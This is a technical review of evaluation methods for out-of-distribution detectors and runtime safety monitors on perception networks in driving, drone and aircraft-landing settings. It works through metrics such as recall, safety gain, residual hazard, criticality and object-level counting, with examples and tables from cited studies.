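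*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), where Ω(*x*) is the correct answer. Any other input is out of model scope. Retraining the network changes its scope, but whether an input is OOD depends only on the task and the training data. Two networks trained on the same images therefore share one set of OOD inputs but make different errors.

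A network can fail to learn a traffic sign because its training data had too few examples of it. Hodge and colleagues note that this can also happen because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

The boundary of the OOD set is also vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step. At the second step, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13 per cent, but it still classified more than 80 per cent of the images correctly. Researchers have to decide whether such images count as OOD, which is much more arbitrary than checking an answer against a label. The boundary is clearer for unknown classes, because a classifier is always wrong on them.

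### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection substitutes for error detection. They paired each of three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers) with nine OOD sets. Of these nine, three contained unknown classes, three contained altered images (brighter, blurred or coarsely pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. They used two network designs with each of the 27 OOD sets, which gave 54 test scenarios.

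The researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the labels to flag every OOD image and no ID image. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it caught. For unknown classes, the median recall over 18 experiments was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks.

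The perfect detector missed only errors on familiar images. An example with invented numbers shows why its result is worse for altered images. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 500 wrong, and 10,000 images of unknown classes, which it gets wrong by definition. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95 per cent. Now replace the unknown classes with 10,000 blurred images, of which the network gets 2,000 wrong. The detector catches 2,000 of the 2,500 errors, or 80 per cent, and 8,000 of its 10,000 alarms are for images that the network got right. Recall therefore depends on the mix of images, and errors on familiar inputs make up a larger share of errors on the road, where unfamiliar objects are rare.

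The ranking of detectors also changed. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once on finding OOD images and once on finding errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's hidden-layer activations on training images and raises an alarm when a new image's activations fall outside them, had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out for OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor using the OOD results could therefore have missed the one that caught the most errors. The other five monitors need a threshold, and the researchers chose the one that gave each monitor the best balance of precision and recall, so the comparison does not show how these monitors would perform at a threshold fixed in advance.

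These networks assign one label to a small still image and don't locate objects, so 0.93 is not an estimate for a vehicle. The argument still applies to vehicles, because any network that makes mistakes on familiar scenes will make some that a perfect OOD detector doesn't flag.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that testing a classifier on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together is more realistic but rarely done.

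*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises common detectors from the opposite direction. Some detectors flag an input as OOD when the network is uncertain, and others when its hidden-layer activations are unusual. The paper shows that both approaches lead to errors that better training does not remove. A half-hidden pedestrian, for example, can make a network uncertain without being unfamiliar. An alarm in that case is a false alarm for OOD detection, but the vehicle may need it. The paper therefore shows a weakness in these methods as OOD detectors but does not settle how well they find the network's errors.

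Guérin and colleagues also found an easy way to catch more errors. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong, so the monitor learns to accept some errors as normal. Leaving out the images the network got wrong raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

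Counting errors still treats every error as equally bad. Reading a "speed limit 30" sign as "20" is much less serious than reading a stop sign as "speed limit 30". *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and proposes three scores that can account for such differences.

The scores compare three versions of the same system: one without a monitor, one with a monitor, and one with perfect perception. For each input *x*, the evaluator estimates a safety return *S*(*x*), which adds up how safe the system is from then on, and a mission return *M*(*x*), which adds up how well it does its job. Averaged over the test inputs, the scores are:

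- Safety gain = average of *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)
- Residual hazard = average of *S*(perfect perception) − *S*(with monitor)
- Availability cost = average of *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the system would have without a monitor. The averages describe real driving only if the test inputs are representative of it.

In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 for an error without an alarm and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 for a correct output that the monitor rejects and 1 otherwise. The three scores are then the shares of all cases that are hits, misses and false alarms. The invented test in the first section had 180 hits, 20 misses and 50 false alarms among 1,200 cases, so its safety gain is 0.150, its residual hazard 0.017 and its availability cost 0.042. The familiar rates follow by division:

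recall = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

false alarm rate = availability cost / (1 − safety gain − residual hazard)

A monitor can increase its safety gain simply by rejecting more outputs, so it is useful to calculate the shares of wrong and correct outputs it rejects. In one experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor used a classifier's hidden layers to find its errors on CIFAR-10 images, some with altered brightness. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore rejected 23 per cent of the wrong outputs and 23 per cent of the correct ones, so rejecting images at random would have worked as well. A monitor built on an autoencoder rejected 57 per cent of the wrong outputs, but also 45 per cent of the correct ones.

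### Errors, collisions and stopped cars

Guerin and colleagues then applied the scores to a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes when an object detection network locates a pedestrian inside a danger zone ahead. The monitor checks the image for low contrast, which can indicate fog or a faulty camera, and checks that objects don't appear abruptly from one frame to the next. If either check fails, the car stops. The researchers ran the 220-frame scene 53 times, with twelve kinds of image disturbance such as smoke, rain, sun flare and noise.

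One study scored a monitor in two ways. The first method counts frames in which the network misses a pedestrian or reports one who isn't there. The second counts collisions and the time the car spends stopped.

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and stopped time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

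The monitor looks good when measured by frames. It flags 76 per cent of the frames with errors (0.187 / 0.247) and rejects 9 per cent of the others. The collision results are worse. Without the monitor, eight of the 53 runs (15 per cent) ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only four of these accidents, and it also prevented most of the driving.

The safety results differ because most frames with errors don't lead to a collision. The car needs to detect the pedestrian in only one frame, if it does so early enough. A collision happens when the network keeps missing the pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm. In this simulation, any alarm stops the car at once, so the monitor can't have raised one before the impact in any of the four remaining accidents. Its misses were concentrated in a few runs, which an average over frames doesn't show.

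The availability results differ because the car stops at the first alarm and does not start again, so it loses every remaining frame. If the monitor raises an alarm at frame 44 of a 220-frame run that would otherwise have continued to the end, the car loses 176 frames, or 0.8 of the run, but the frame count would include only one rejected frame.

The simulation overstates the safety gain because real cars can't stop between two frames. It also overstates the loss of availability, since a real car could drive on after a false alarm. The safety score leaves out the risk to a driver behind. "Half" is a very rough estimate because it rests on eight accidents in one staged scene, but the experiment shows that a detector can score well on individual frames and still perform poorly in traffic.

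In another of Guerin and colleagues' experiments, a drone making an emergency landing in a city uses a camera to find spots without roads or buildings. A monitor re-examines each candidate spot at higher resolution and can reject it. When the researchers graded each decision separately, safety gain was 0.805 and residual hazard 0.195, so the monitor removed about four fifths of the hazard. When they graded where the drone ended up, the scores were 0.108 and 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third. If the monitor rejects a good spot, there may be no other safe one, and the drone then opens a parachute wherever it is. Grading each decision separately leaves out that risk because it penalises the monitor only for accepting dangerous spots.

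### Three monitors on an aircraft's camera

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores to compare an OOD detector with other monitors. The monitored network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach. The OOD detector checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) lie within the usual range of the training images. A third monitor looks for unusual activations inside the network.

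The main test used 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one runway. The table's first three columns of figures come from the study, and the last two are calculated from them using the divisions above.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Flight position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
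| OOD detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Network activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Without monitors, the network was wrong on about a fifth of the images. Together, the three monitors rejected about half of these errors but reduced availability by about 0.3. Their combined gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues read as evidence that the monitors complement each other. They acknowledge that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

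The last two columns are less favourable. The OOD detector rejected correct outputs almost as often as wrong ones, so on these images an alarm was barely evidence of an error. All three monitors together rejected 41 per cent of the images and caught 48 per cent of the errors, whereas rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 per cent. Only the activation monitor did clearly better than chance.

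The result was different when the researchers damaged the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of them. The activation monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors, probably because the noise disturbs the activations it relies on. The OOD detector caught them all, but only by rejecting every image. This is a good reason to keep an OOD detector even if the aim is to catch errors, since the detector doesn't depend on the network that is failing.

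The detector was less useful in milder conditions. In the thickest fog, the network still classified 71 per cent of the images correctly, but the detector rejected 95 per cent of all the images. With a medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable because such conditions are rare. Such rejection is harder to accept for a road vehicle, which could be in fog for a whole morning and would have to stop in traffic.

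"Hazard" in this study still means any error. An image counts as dangerous if the network misses the runway or reports a false one, and a box that overlaps the true runway too little counts as both errors. The researchers did not test whether these errors would have caused a bad landing.

### Missed objects and missed stopped cars

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) evaluates monitors that predict whether an object detection network will miss something in a real driving image, based on the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality. It scores the monitors first with any missed object counted as an error, then with only missed cars in the region directly ahead, where a stopped car could lead to a crash.

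Without a monitor, the hazard (safety gain plus residual hazard) was about 0.4 in the first evaluation and about 0.005 in the second. So only about one in 80 images with a missed object had a dangerous miss. A safety engineer can learn very little about so small a subset from an overall error rate.

The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose uses fuzzy rules, which are readable if-then statements about driving conditions. On the dangerous misses, its safety gain was 0.0 and its availability cost was 0.032, so it caught none of them. A neural network used as the monitor caught about 85 per cent, but rejected 77 per cent of the other images. The fuzzy monitor's safety gain of zero doesn't support Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that it can protect against dangerous misses without hurting availability, although its availability cost was low.

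The results don't allow a reliable ranking of the monitors either. The hazard without a monitor should be the same in every row, since the network and images don't change, yet it varies between 0.0038 and 0.0057. Given the size of the test set, there can have been only about a dozen dangerous misses. Each counted as a crash, although in the scenario that Salvi and colleagues use, the object-tracking software loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash follows after five more. Treating one missed frame as a crash is cautious, but the count of dangerous errors then exceeds the number of likely accidents.

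### How to judge whether an error is hazardous

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) defines an object's criticality as how necessary it is to perceive the object to avoid a safety-critical situation. Ordinary detection scores do not account for it. In one of the paper's simulated scenes, the network misses a car that approaches from the left and is about to hit the vehicle. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall over all objects, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the network finds most of the other cars. A score that takes criticality into account falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames.

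The simplest rules use distance and speed. Distance alone is not enough, because a car 20 metres ahead may be driving away. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed course or speed. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives each object a weight that combines three values between 0 and 1, based on distance, whether the paths collide, and time to collision. Missing an object with a high weight then lowers the detector's recall more than missing one with a low weight.

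Each value in this model drops to zero beyond a limit the user sets, such as 30 metres for distance. A vehicle at 100 km/h covers 30 metres in just over a second, so a distance limit suited to city streets would be far too short on a motorway.

Another approach scores an error by its effect on the vehicle's plan. A planner computes where the vehicle is likely to go, once from the true objects and once from the objects the network reported. The score, called planning KL divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions are and is zero if the network's errors don't change the prediction. It can register a ghost object that causes needless braking as well as a missed pedestrian. But it depends on the planner. If the planner would ignore a pedestrian anyway, missing that pedestrian appears harmless. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors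 in Autonomous Driving*, compared this score with the three-part weight on real driving scenes, some with deliberately added errors. They found that both indicate safety, but from different perspectives, and recommended using them together.

An object can be dangerous even when the network has detected it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, require that the predicted box cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and be no farther away than the object. If part of a truck sticks out of its box, the planner may treat that part as free road. They don't require the correct label, since a vehicle should avoid hitting objects of any class. By this standard, labelling an unknown animal as a dog is not a hazardous error if the box is right, although a classification benchmark would still count it as an error. The standard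 doesn't work for road signs, because the vehicle needs the correct label to respond to them.

Researchers also disagree about whether some collisions should count more than others. Liao and colleagues see no safety reason to give one object more weight than another. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply criticality by the expected severity of the collision, which for a pedestrian depends on the vehicle's speed and the person's age. Severity matters if the acceptance criterion concerns deaths or serious injuries, but weighting by it would only obscure the count if the criterion is a number of collisions.

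### Two missed pedestrians

Gamerdinger and colleagues turn the time to collision *T*, in seconds, into a criticality between 0 and 1:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (*T* − 2.5)))

The result is close to 1 at one second, exactly 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and close to 0 at four seconds. They use this curve for vehicles, but it can be calculated for pedestrians too.

Suppose the example vehicle is driving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and its network misses two pedestrians, both 15 metres ahead. Anna is standing in the vehicle's lane, and Ben is on the pavement, one metre to the side of the vehicle's path. For Anna, the time to collision is 15 / 10 = 1.5 seconds, and the criticality is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 0.95. Ben is not on a collision course, so his time to collision is infinite and his criticality is 0. Under the rule, missing Anna is a hazardous error and missing Ben is a harmless one.

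Half a second later, Ben starts to walk into the road at 1.4 metres per second. He will reach the vehicle's path in 0.7 seconds, and the vehicle, now 10 metres away, will get there in one second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 7 metres to stop. That leaves 3 metres, or 0.3 seconds (three frames at 10 frames per second), to detect him and start braking. The rule now gives Ben a criticality of 0.99, but the vehicle has lost half a second in which it could have slowed as a precaution.

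The rule went wrong because it assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. Because time to collision overlooks near misses, Gamerdinger and colleagues add a measure for vehicles of how close the two vehicles will come. Anything that will pass within about 4.5 metres scores at least 0.5. Applied to pedestrians, this measure would give a criticality of almost 1 to Ben from the start, but also to nearly everyone walking along a narrow pavement. Most of the errors counted as hazardous would then involve people who never step into the road.

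For pedestrians, Gamerdinger and colleagues instead draw a circle whose radius is the distance the person covers in four seconds, which is 5 to 6 metres at normal walking speed. The criticality is 1 if the vehicle is inside the circle. The radius doesn't depend on the vehicle's speed. When Ben steps out, the vehicle is 10 metres away and still outside his circle, and by the time it enters, it no longer has the 7 metres it needs to stop. While he stands still, his speed is zero, so the circle's radius is zero too. A rule for pedestrians has to account for where the person could go and how much room the vehicle needs to stop.

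Time to collision can also make an error look worse than it is. If the vehicle is already braking for a red light and will stop well before Anna, failing to detect her changes nothing, but a calculation from the current speed still gives 1.5 seconds. A score based on the planned path would count this error as harmless.

The positions and speeds in such a calculation should be the true ones, from human labels or a simulator. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* notes that an object's weight can change when it is calculated from the network's own estimates. If the network places a pedestrian too far away, the error would look less serious than it is, and if the network misses the pedestrian entirely, there is no estimated position to use.

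An acceptance criterion in events per hour also requires the developer to choose a cut-off that decides whether each error counts. With the curve above, a cut-off of 0.5 counts errors with less than 2.5 seconds to collision. At 36 km/h the vehicle travels 25 metres in that time, which is ample room to brake. At 130 km/h it travels 90 metres but needs 93 to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. The cut-off would therefore leave out errors about stationary objects that the vehicle can no longer avoid by braking.

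## Counting objects rather than images or pixels

An OOD detector's miss rate depends on the unit of counting. Evaluations use four units: the whole image, the single pixel, the box that the perception network draws around a detected object, and the real object. The same alarms can give a recall of 95 per cent in one unit and 38 per cent in another.

### One road in four units

Suppose a wooden pallet lies on the road and an unusual poster hangs on a wall nearby. If the detector flags the poster but misses the pallet, scoring by image counts a hit, because the image contains something unfamiliar and the detector raised an alarm. In *VOS*, which presents a method for training networks to recognise unfamiliar objects, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) object to scoring whole images because an image can be unfamiliar in one region and ordinary everywhere else.

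Scoring by pixel shows where the alarm was, but large objects dominate the result. In a test with one obstacle of 50,000 pixels and ten obstacles of 200 pixels each, a detector that finds only the large one has a pixel recall of 50,000 / 52,000, or 96 per cent. Its object recall is 1 / 11, or 9 per cent. The ten obstacles it misses may look small because they are farther away, in which case the vehicle would still have time to brake for them.

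| Unit | What counts as a hit | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Image | An alarm anywhere in an image with an unfamiliar object | Alarms for the wrong thing |
| Pixel | A flagged pixel on an unfamiliar object | Small objects missed entirely |
| Predicted box | A flagged box | Objects for which the network drew no box |
| Real object | A flagged region that overlaps the object enough | Objects that nobody labelled |

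The choice of unit also affects how false alarms are measured. A test has a definite number of ordinary images, pixels or boxes, so an evaluator can calculate the share that raised an alarm. Evaluators can't calculate this share for real objects, because nobody can count the places without an object. Evaluations by object therefore report precision or the number of false alarms per image. The missing share matters little for a safety case, which needs false alarms per hour.

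### The protocol that scores only boxes

An object detection network typically produces about a thousand candidate boxes for an image, each with a confidence value. It discards those below a confidence threshold, which developers usually set to maximize accuracy on familiar test images. The OOD detector scores the remaining boxes and applies its own threshold. If the network draws no box around an object, the OOD detector cannot score that object.

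Most research on OOD detection for such networks follows a protocol that Du and colleagues introduced:

1. Train the network on one of two collections. Pascal-VOC has 20 everyday classes, such as dogs and chairs, and BDD100K has ten classes of road users, traffic lights and signs.
2. Run the network on familiar test images and treat every box as ID.
3. Run it on images from two general photo collections, COCO and OpenImages, chosen because they contain none of the known classes. Treat every box as OOD, since any label the network gives it must be wrong.
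4. Compute AUROC and FPR95 from the two groups of boxes.

Du and colleagues treat the ID boxes as positives, so their FPR95 is the miss rate at 5 per cent false alarms.

Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, use the same protocol and images. Their detector leaves the perception network unchanged and adds a small second network that judges each predicted box from its hidden-layer activations. With a perception network trained on Pascal-VOC and tested on OpenImages, the miss rate fell from 48.3 per cent for the best earlier method to 17.7 per cent. This is a large improvement in judging boxes, but neither paper's main results count unknown objects for which the network predicted no box.

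Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. The network draws boxes around 40 of them, and the OOD detector flags 38 of the 40. The reported recall is 38 / 40, or 95 per cent, while 62 of the 100 objects raised no alarm. The two figures are related by

recall over real objects = share of objects with a box × share of those boxes flagged

which gives 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. A perfect OOD detector would raise this only to 0.40. The reported figure can even improve while the vehicle's perception gets worse. If a retrained network drew boxes around just 20 of the objects and the detector flagged all 20, reported recall would rise to 100 per cent and recall over real objects would fall to 20.

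### Matching boxes to real objects

To count real objects, the evaluator needs a human-drawn box around each one and a rule for when a predicted box matches it. The usual rule sets a threshold on intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 90 pixels wide and 60 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 30 pixels further right. They share 60 × 60 = 3,600 pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.5, the most common threshold for a match.

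With the matches in hand, every unknown object has one of three outcomes. It is found if a matching box raises an alarm. It is misclassified if a matching box passes as a known class, and ignored if no box matches. Researchers in open-set object detection, a neighbouring field that trains networks to report unknown objects as a class of their own, have several measures built on these outcomes:

- Unknown recall is the number of objects found, divided by all unknown objects.
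- Absolute open-set error is the number of misclassified objects.
- Wilderness impact compares that number with all the detections to which the network gave a known label.

In the example with 100 objects, unknown recall is 38 per cent and the absolute open-set error is 2, if the two unflagged boxes match their objects. If the network reported 1,000 objects of known classes in the same images, the wilderness impact would be about 0.2 per cent. Adding more ordinary traffic to the test would lower this figure, even though the network would treat the unknown objects as before.

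Neither error measure includes the 60 ignored objects. A network that never draws a box around an unknown object gets a perfect score of zero on both, so they mean little unless unknown recall is reported with them.

### How many unknown objects get no box

*FindMeIfYouCan* applies these measures to the boxes-only protocol. It first counts the protocol's OOD images that received no box, which made up 24 to 59 per cent of the total, depending on the network and the image collection. The highest share came from a Faster R-CNN, a widely used type of detection network, trained on the road scenes of BDD100K and tested on OpenImages. Wilson and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.64 for the same pairing and type of network, but images without a box do not affect such a score.

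They then removed faulty images, added new ones and sorted the resulting 7,767 images by how much the unknown objects resemble the known classes. The "near" and "far" sets are for networks trained on Pascal-VOC, and the "farther" sets are for networks trained on BDD100K, whose road scenes have little in common with the general photographs. The table shows three of the many combinations. ID boxes are again the positives, so the miss rate is the published FPR95. The last column is what remains after subtracting the found and misclassified objects.

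| Network, OOD score and test set | AUROC | Boxes missed at 5% false alarms | Objects found | Objects misclassified | Objects ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD, COCO-farther | 96.6 | 15.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis, COCO-farther | 99.1 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN, COCO-near | 87.4 | 44.8% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |

LaRD and Mahalanobis compare the hidden-layer activations for a box with those for training objects, and GEN measures how spread out the class probabilities are. With LaRD, the detector flagged 84 per cent of the boxes on unfamiliar images but found only 4 per cent of the unknown objects. Of the flagged boxes, 21 per cent matched a labelled unknown object. The rest were poorly placed, on the background, or on something without a label, but the boxes-only protocol counts them all as hits.

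The GEN combination has the lowest AUROC of the three and the highest recall over objects, largely because of the choice of images. A network trained on horses will often draw a box around a zebra, which the OOD detector can then flag. Objects that look like nothing in the training data are more likely to get no box. Averaged over networks, the methods found about 14 per cent of the unknown objects in the near sets, but between 3 and 9 per cent in the farther sets. Near classes, which are usually the harder ones in image classification, are easier to locate in object detection, though also easier to mistake for a known class.

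These percentages don't estimate performance in a vehicle, because the networks in the first two rows were trained on road scenes and tested on unrelated photographs, in which they were unlikely to draw boxes. RT-DETR's lead over Faster R-CNN is also doubtful as evidence. Its developers had pre-trained it on COCO, the source of the test images, so it may have found more of the "unknown" objects partly because it had already been trained on their classes.

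The benchmark suggests that AUROC still has some value for this task. Across all combinations, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with unknown recall and most of the other object measures, with absolute coefficients between 0.56 and 0.70. They did not correlate with the precision of the alarms.

An object detection network learns in training to treat everything outside its classes as background, so it can be expected to ignore some objects. A lower confidence threshold would pass more candidate boxes to the OOD detector, but it would also produce more boxes on empty road. The miss rate over real objects therefore depends on the network's threshold and the OOD detector's, and a safety case has to state both.

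### Connected regions of pixels

A detector that scores every pixel avoids the problem of missing boxes, but the evaluator then has to turn flagged pixels into objects. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for this and two test sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 street images with 262 unfamiliar objects or groups of objects, which cover from 0.5 to 40 per cent of an image. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 388 obstacles, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

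RoadObstacle21 comes closer to counting hazardous errors, because its task is to find anything lying on the road, whether or not the network was trained on its class. The benchmark scores only the road, so the poster on the wall would be neither a hit nor a false alarm.

The unit is the component, a group of pixels with the same label that touch at a side or a corner. The evaluator compares the true components with the flagged ones as follows:

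1. Apply a threshold to the pixel scores, join neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and delete very small regions.
2. For each true component, take all flagged regions that touch it and compute an adjusted overlap. This is the IoU, except that flagged pixels lying on other true components don't count towards the total area.
3. Count the component as found if its adjusted overlap exceeds a chosen limit, and as missed otherwise.
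4. For each flagged region, compute the share of its pixels that lie on true components. If this share does not exceed the limit, the region is a false alarm.
5. Combine the counts into F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms).

The adjustment matters when objects are close together. Suppose two crates of 400 pixels each lie almost side by side, and a single flagged region of 900 pixels covers both plus 100 pixels of road. The ordinary IoU for either crate is 400 / 900, or 0.44, so both would count as missed at a limit of 0.5. Leaving out the other crate's pixels gives 400 / 500, or 0.8, so both count as found. Chan and colleagues justify the adjustment by arguing that a vehicle needs to know about every obstructed area, whether one object or two are in the way.

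They also average F1 over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) uses the same measures for its benchmark, on the grounds that pixel scores don't evaluate small anomalies properly.

### When pixels and objects rank methods differently

Chan and colleagues also ran their evaluation on LostAndFound, an older set of German street scenes from which they used 1,709 obstacles. On that dataset, ODIN, adapted to score pixels, swaps places in the ranking with image resynthesis, which uses a generative network to redraw the scene and looks for differences from the camera image.

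Image resynthesis scores better than ODIN on both pixel measures. Its AUPR is 57.1, against 51.0 for ODIN. With obstacles as the positives, FPR95 is the share of other pixels falsely flagged when a detector catches 95 per cent of obstacle pixels. It is 8.8 per cent for image resynthesis and 30.7 per cent for ODIN. But ODIN has the higher average F1 by component, 38.1 against 21.5. A developer who chose by pixel scores would have picked the method that does worse at finding whole obstacles and avoiding false ones.

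The results on RoadObstacle21 show a different kind of disagreement. Road inpainting redraws the road surface and compares it with the original image. SynBoost also redraws the scene, but it trains on additional OOD images. Maximised entropy also trains on additional OOD images, to teach the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects.

| Method | Pixel AUPR | Pixel FPR95 | Obstacles missed, limit 0.25 | Obstacles missed, limit 0.75 | False alarms, limit 0.25 | F1, limit 0.25 |
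|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 47.1% | 79 | 240 | 580 | 48.4 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 3.1% | 133 | 286 | 352 | 51.3 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1 | 0.8% | 136 | 247 | 151 | 63.7 |

Road inpainting has by far the worst pixel scores of the three methods, yet at the lower limit it misses 20 per cent of the obstacles, while maximised entropy misses 35 per cent. However, road inpainting raises almost four times as many false alarms. F1 ranks the methods in the same order as the pixel scores because it gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed obstacle. The two errors are rarely equally important in a safety case, so it needs a separate count of each.

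The table doesn't show which method is safer. The benchmark used the test labels to choose the pixel threshold that gave each method its best F1 over pixels, and at those thresholds the methods produced very different numbers of false alarms. Only a comparison at an equal number of false alarms per image would show whether road inpainting finds more objects. Even maximised entropy produces about one false alarm for every two images. At the example vehicle's 10 frames a second, that would be over 16,000 an hour if the test images were typical of the road.

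RoadObstacle21 images contain more than one obstacle on average, which is far from typical of real driving. Precision and F1 measured on them, like AUPR, therefore don't apply to the road. The share of obstacles missed is still a valid estimate if the obstacles and conditions are representative.

### Known objects in the unfamiliar set, and the reverse

The boxes-only protocol works only if the OOD images contain no known classes. Du and colleagues say they checked this by hand, but *FindMeIfYouCan* reports 106 images that show people or parts of people and 142 that show dining tables, both of which are Pascal-VOC classes. The tables were easy to overlook because the existing labels covered the spoons, glasses and food on them, but not the tables.

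When the network correctly boxes a person in one of these images, the protocol treats the box as OOD, so an OOD detector gets a miss for rightly accepting it and a hit for wrongly flagging it. For the networks trained on BDD100K, the benchmark's developers removed images with people and added none, so the new scores can be roughly compared with the earlier ones. On COCO, the AUROC of the highest class probability rose from 75.9 to 80.0, while that of the energy score, another common method, fell from 77.5 to 72.4. Part of the change may come from differences in how the two teams implemented the methods, but the earlier rankings are in doubt either way.

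Benchmarks for image classification have similar faults. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial images, describes two kinds of contamination in tests based on ImageNet, a large photo collection. A class meant to be unfamiliar can overlap with a known one, as hayfield does with hay, or an image can happen to include a known object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

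*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse. In the validation set of ImageNet-1k, which researchers routinely use as familiar data, 655 of the 50,000 images (1.3 per cent) belong to none of the 1,000 known classes. This hardly affects a comparison at 5 per cent false alarms. But a perfect detector would flag all 655 images and get a false alarm rate of 1.3 per cent, thirteen times the 0.1 per cent discussed earlier for the example vehicle. To reach 0.1 per cent on these labels, a developer would have to raise the threshold until the detector accepted most of the 655 images it ought to flag. Testing for a lower false alarm rate therefore requires cleaner familiar data.

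### What the evaluator still has to decide

Counting by object requires several decisions that no standard makes for the developer, and each can change the miss rate considerably.

The number of missed obstacles also depends on the required overlap. On RoadObstacle21, road inpainting misses 79 obstacles at a limit of 0.25 and 240 at 0.75, although its alarms are identical. Its lead over maximised entropy shrinks from 57 obstacles to 7. A strict limit is also harder to meet for distant objects because they appear smaller. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of the object's width, which is 30 pixels for an object 90 pixels wide but only 6 for one 18 pixels wide. If the vehicle will brake in any case, a rough position is often enough at long range, but at close range the planner may need the exact edge to steer around the object. Probability-based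 detection quality (PDQ), a score for networks that output a measure of uncertainty about an object's position, does not use a fixed overlap threshold.

A minimum size for flagged regions limits the distance at which a detector can report an object. Chan and colleagues delete flagged regions below 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and below 50 in RoadObstacle21, sizes they based on the smallest labelled components. In a camera where an object one metre wide spans 100 pixels at 10 metres, a pallet 1.2 metres wide and 0.15 metres high covers 500 pixels at 19 metres and 50 pixels at 60 metres. At 93 metres, the stopping distance from 130 km/h used earlier, it covers about 21 pixels. A developer who adopts the 50-pixel rule to suppress false alarms would therefore delete every correct alarm for the pallet that came early enough for the vehicle to stop. For a motorway vehicle, the minimum region size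 and the smallest object labelled in the test data both have to follow from the stopping distance.

Unlabelled objects distort the results. If the detector flags an unknown object that nobody labelled, the alarm counts as false and precision falls. If it misses the object, the miss isn't counted. This is probably part of the reason for the low precision in *FindMeIfYouCan*, since COCO and OpenImages contain many unlabelled objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* therefore recommends reporting AUROC and FPR95 alongside the object measures, because they don't depend on labels for individual objects. They help in comparing detectors, but a miss rate still needs the missing labels. For a safety case, it is more practical to label everything above a stated size on the road ahead, which is a much smaller area than the whole image. Each object can then be weighted by how critical it is. Objects should also keep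 the same ID across frames, so that 30 images of one pallet can count as a single encounter.

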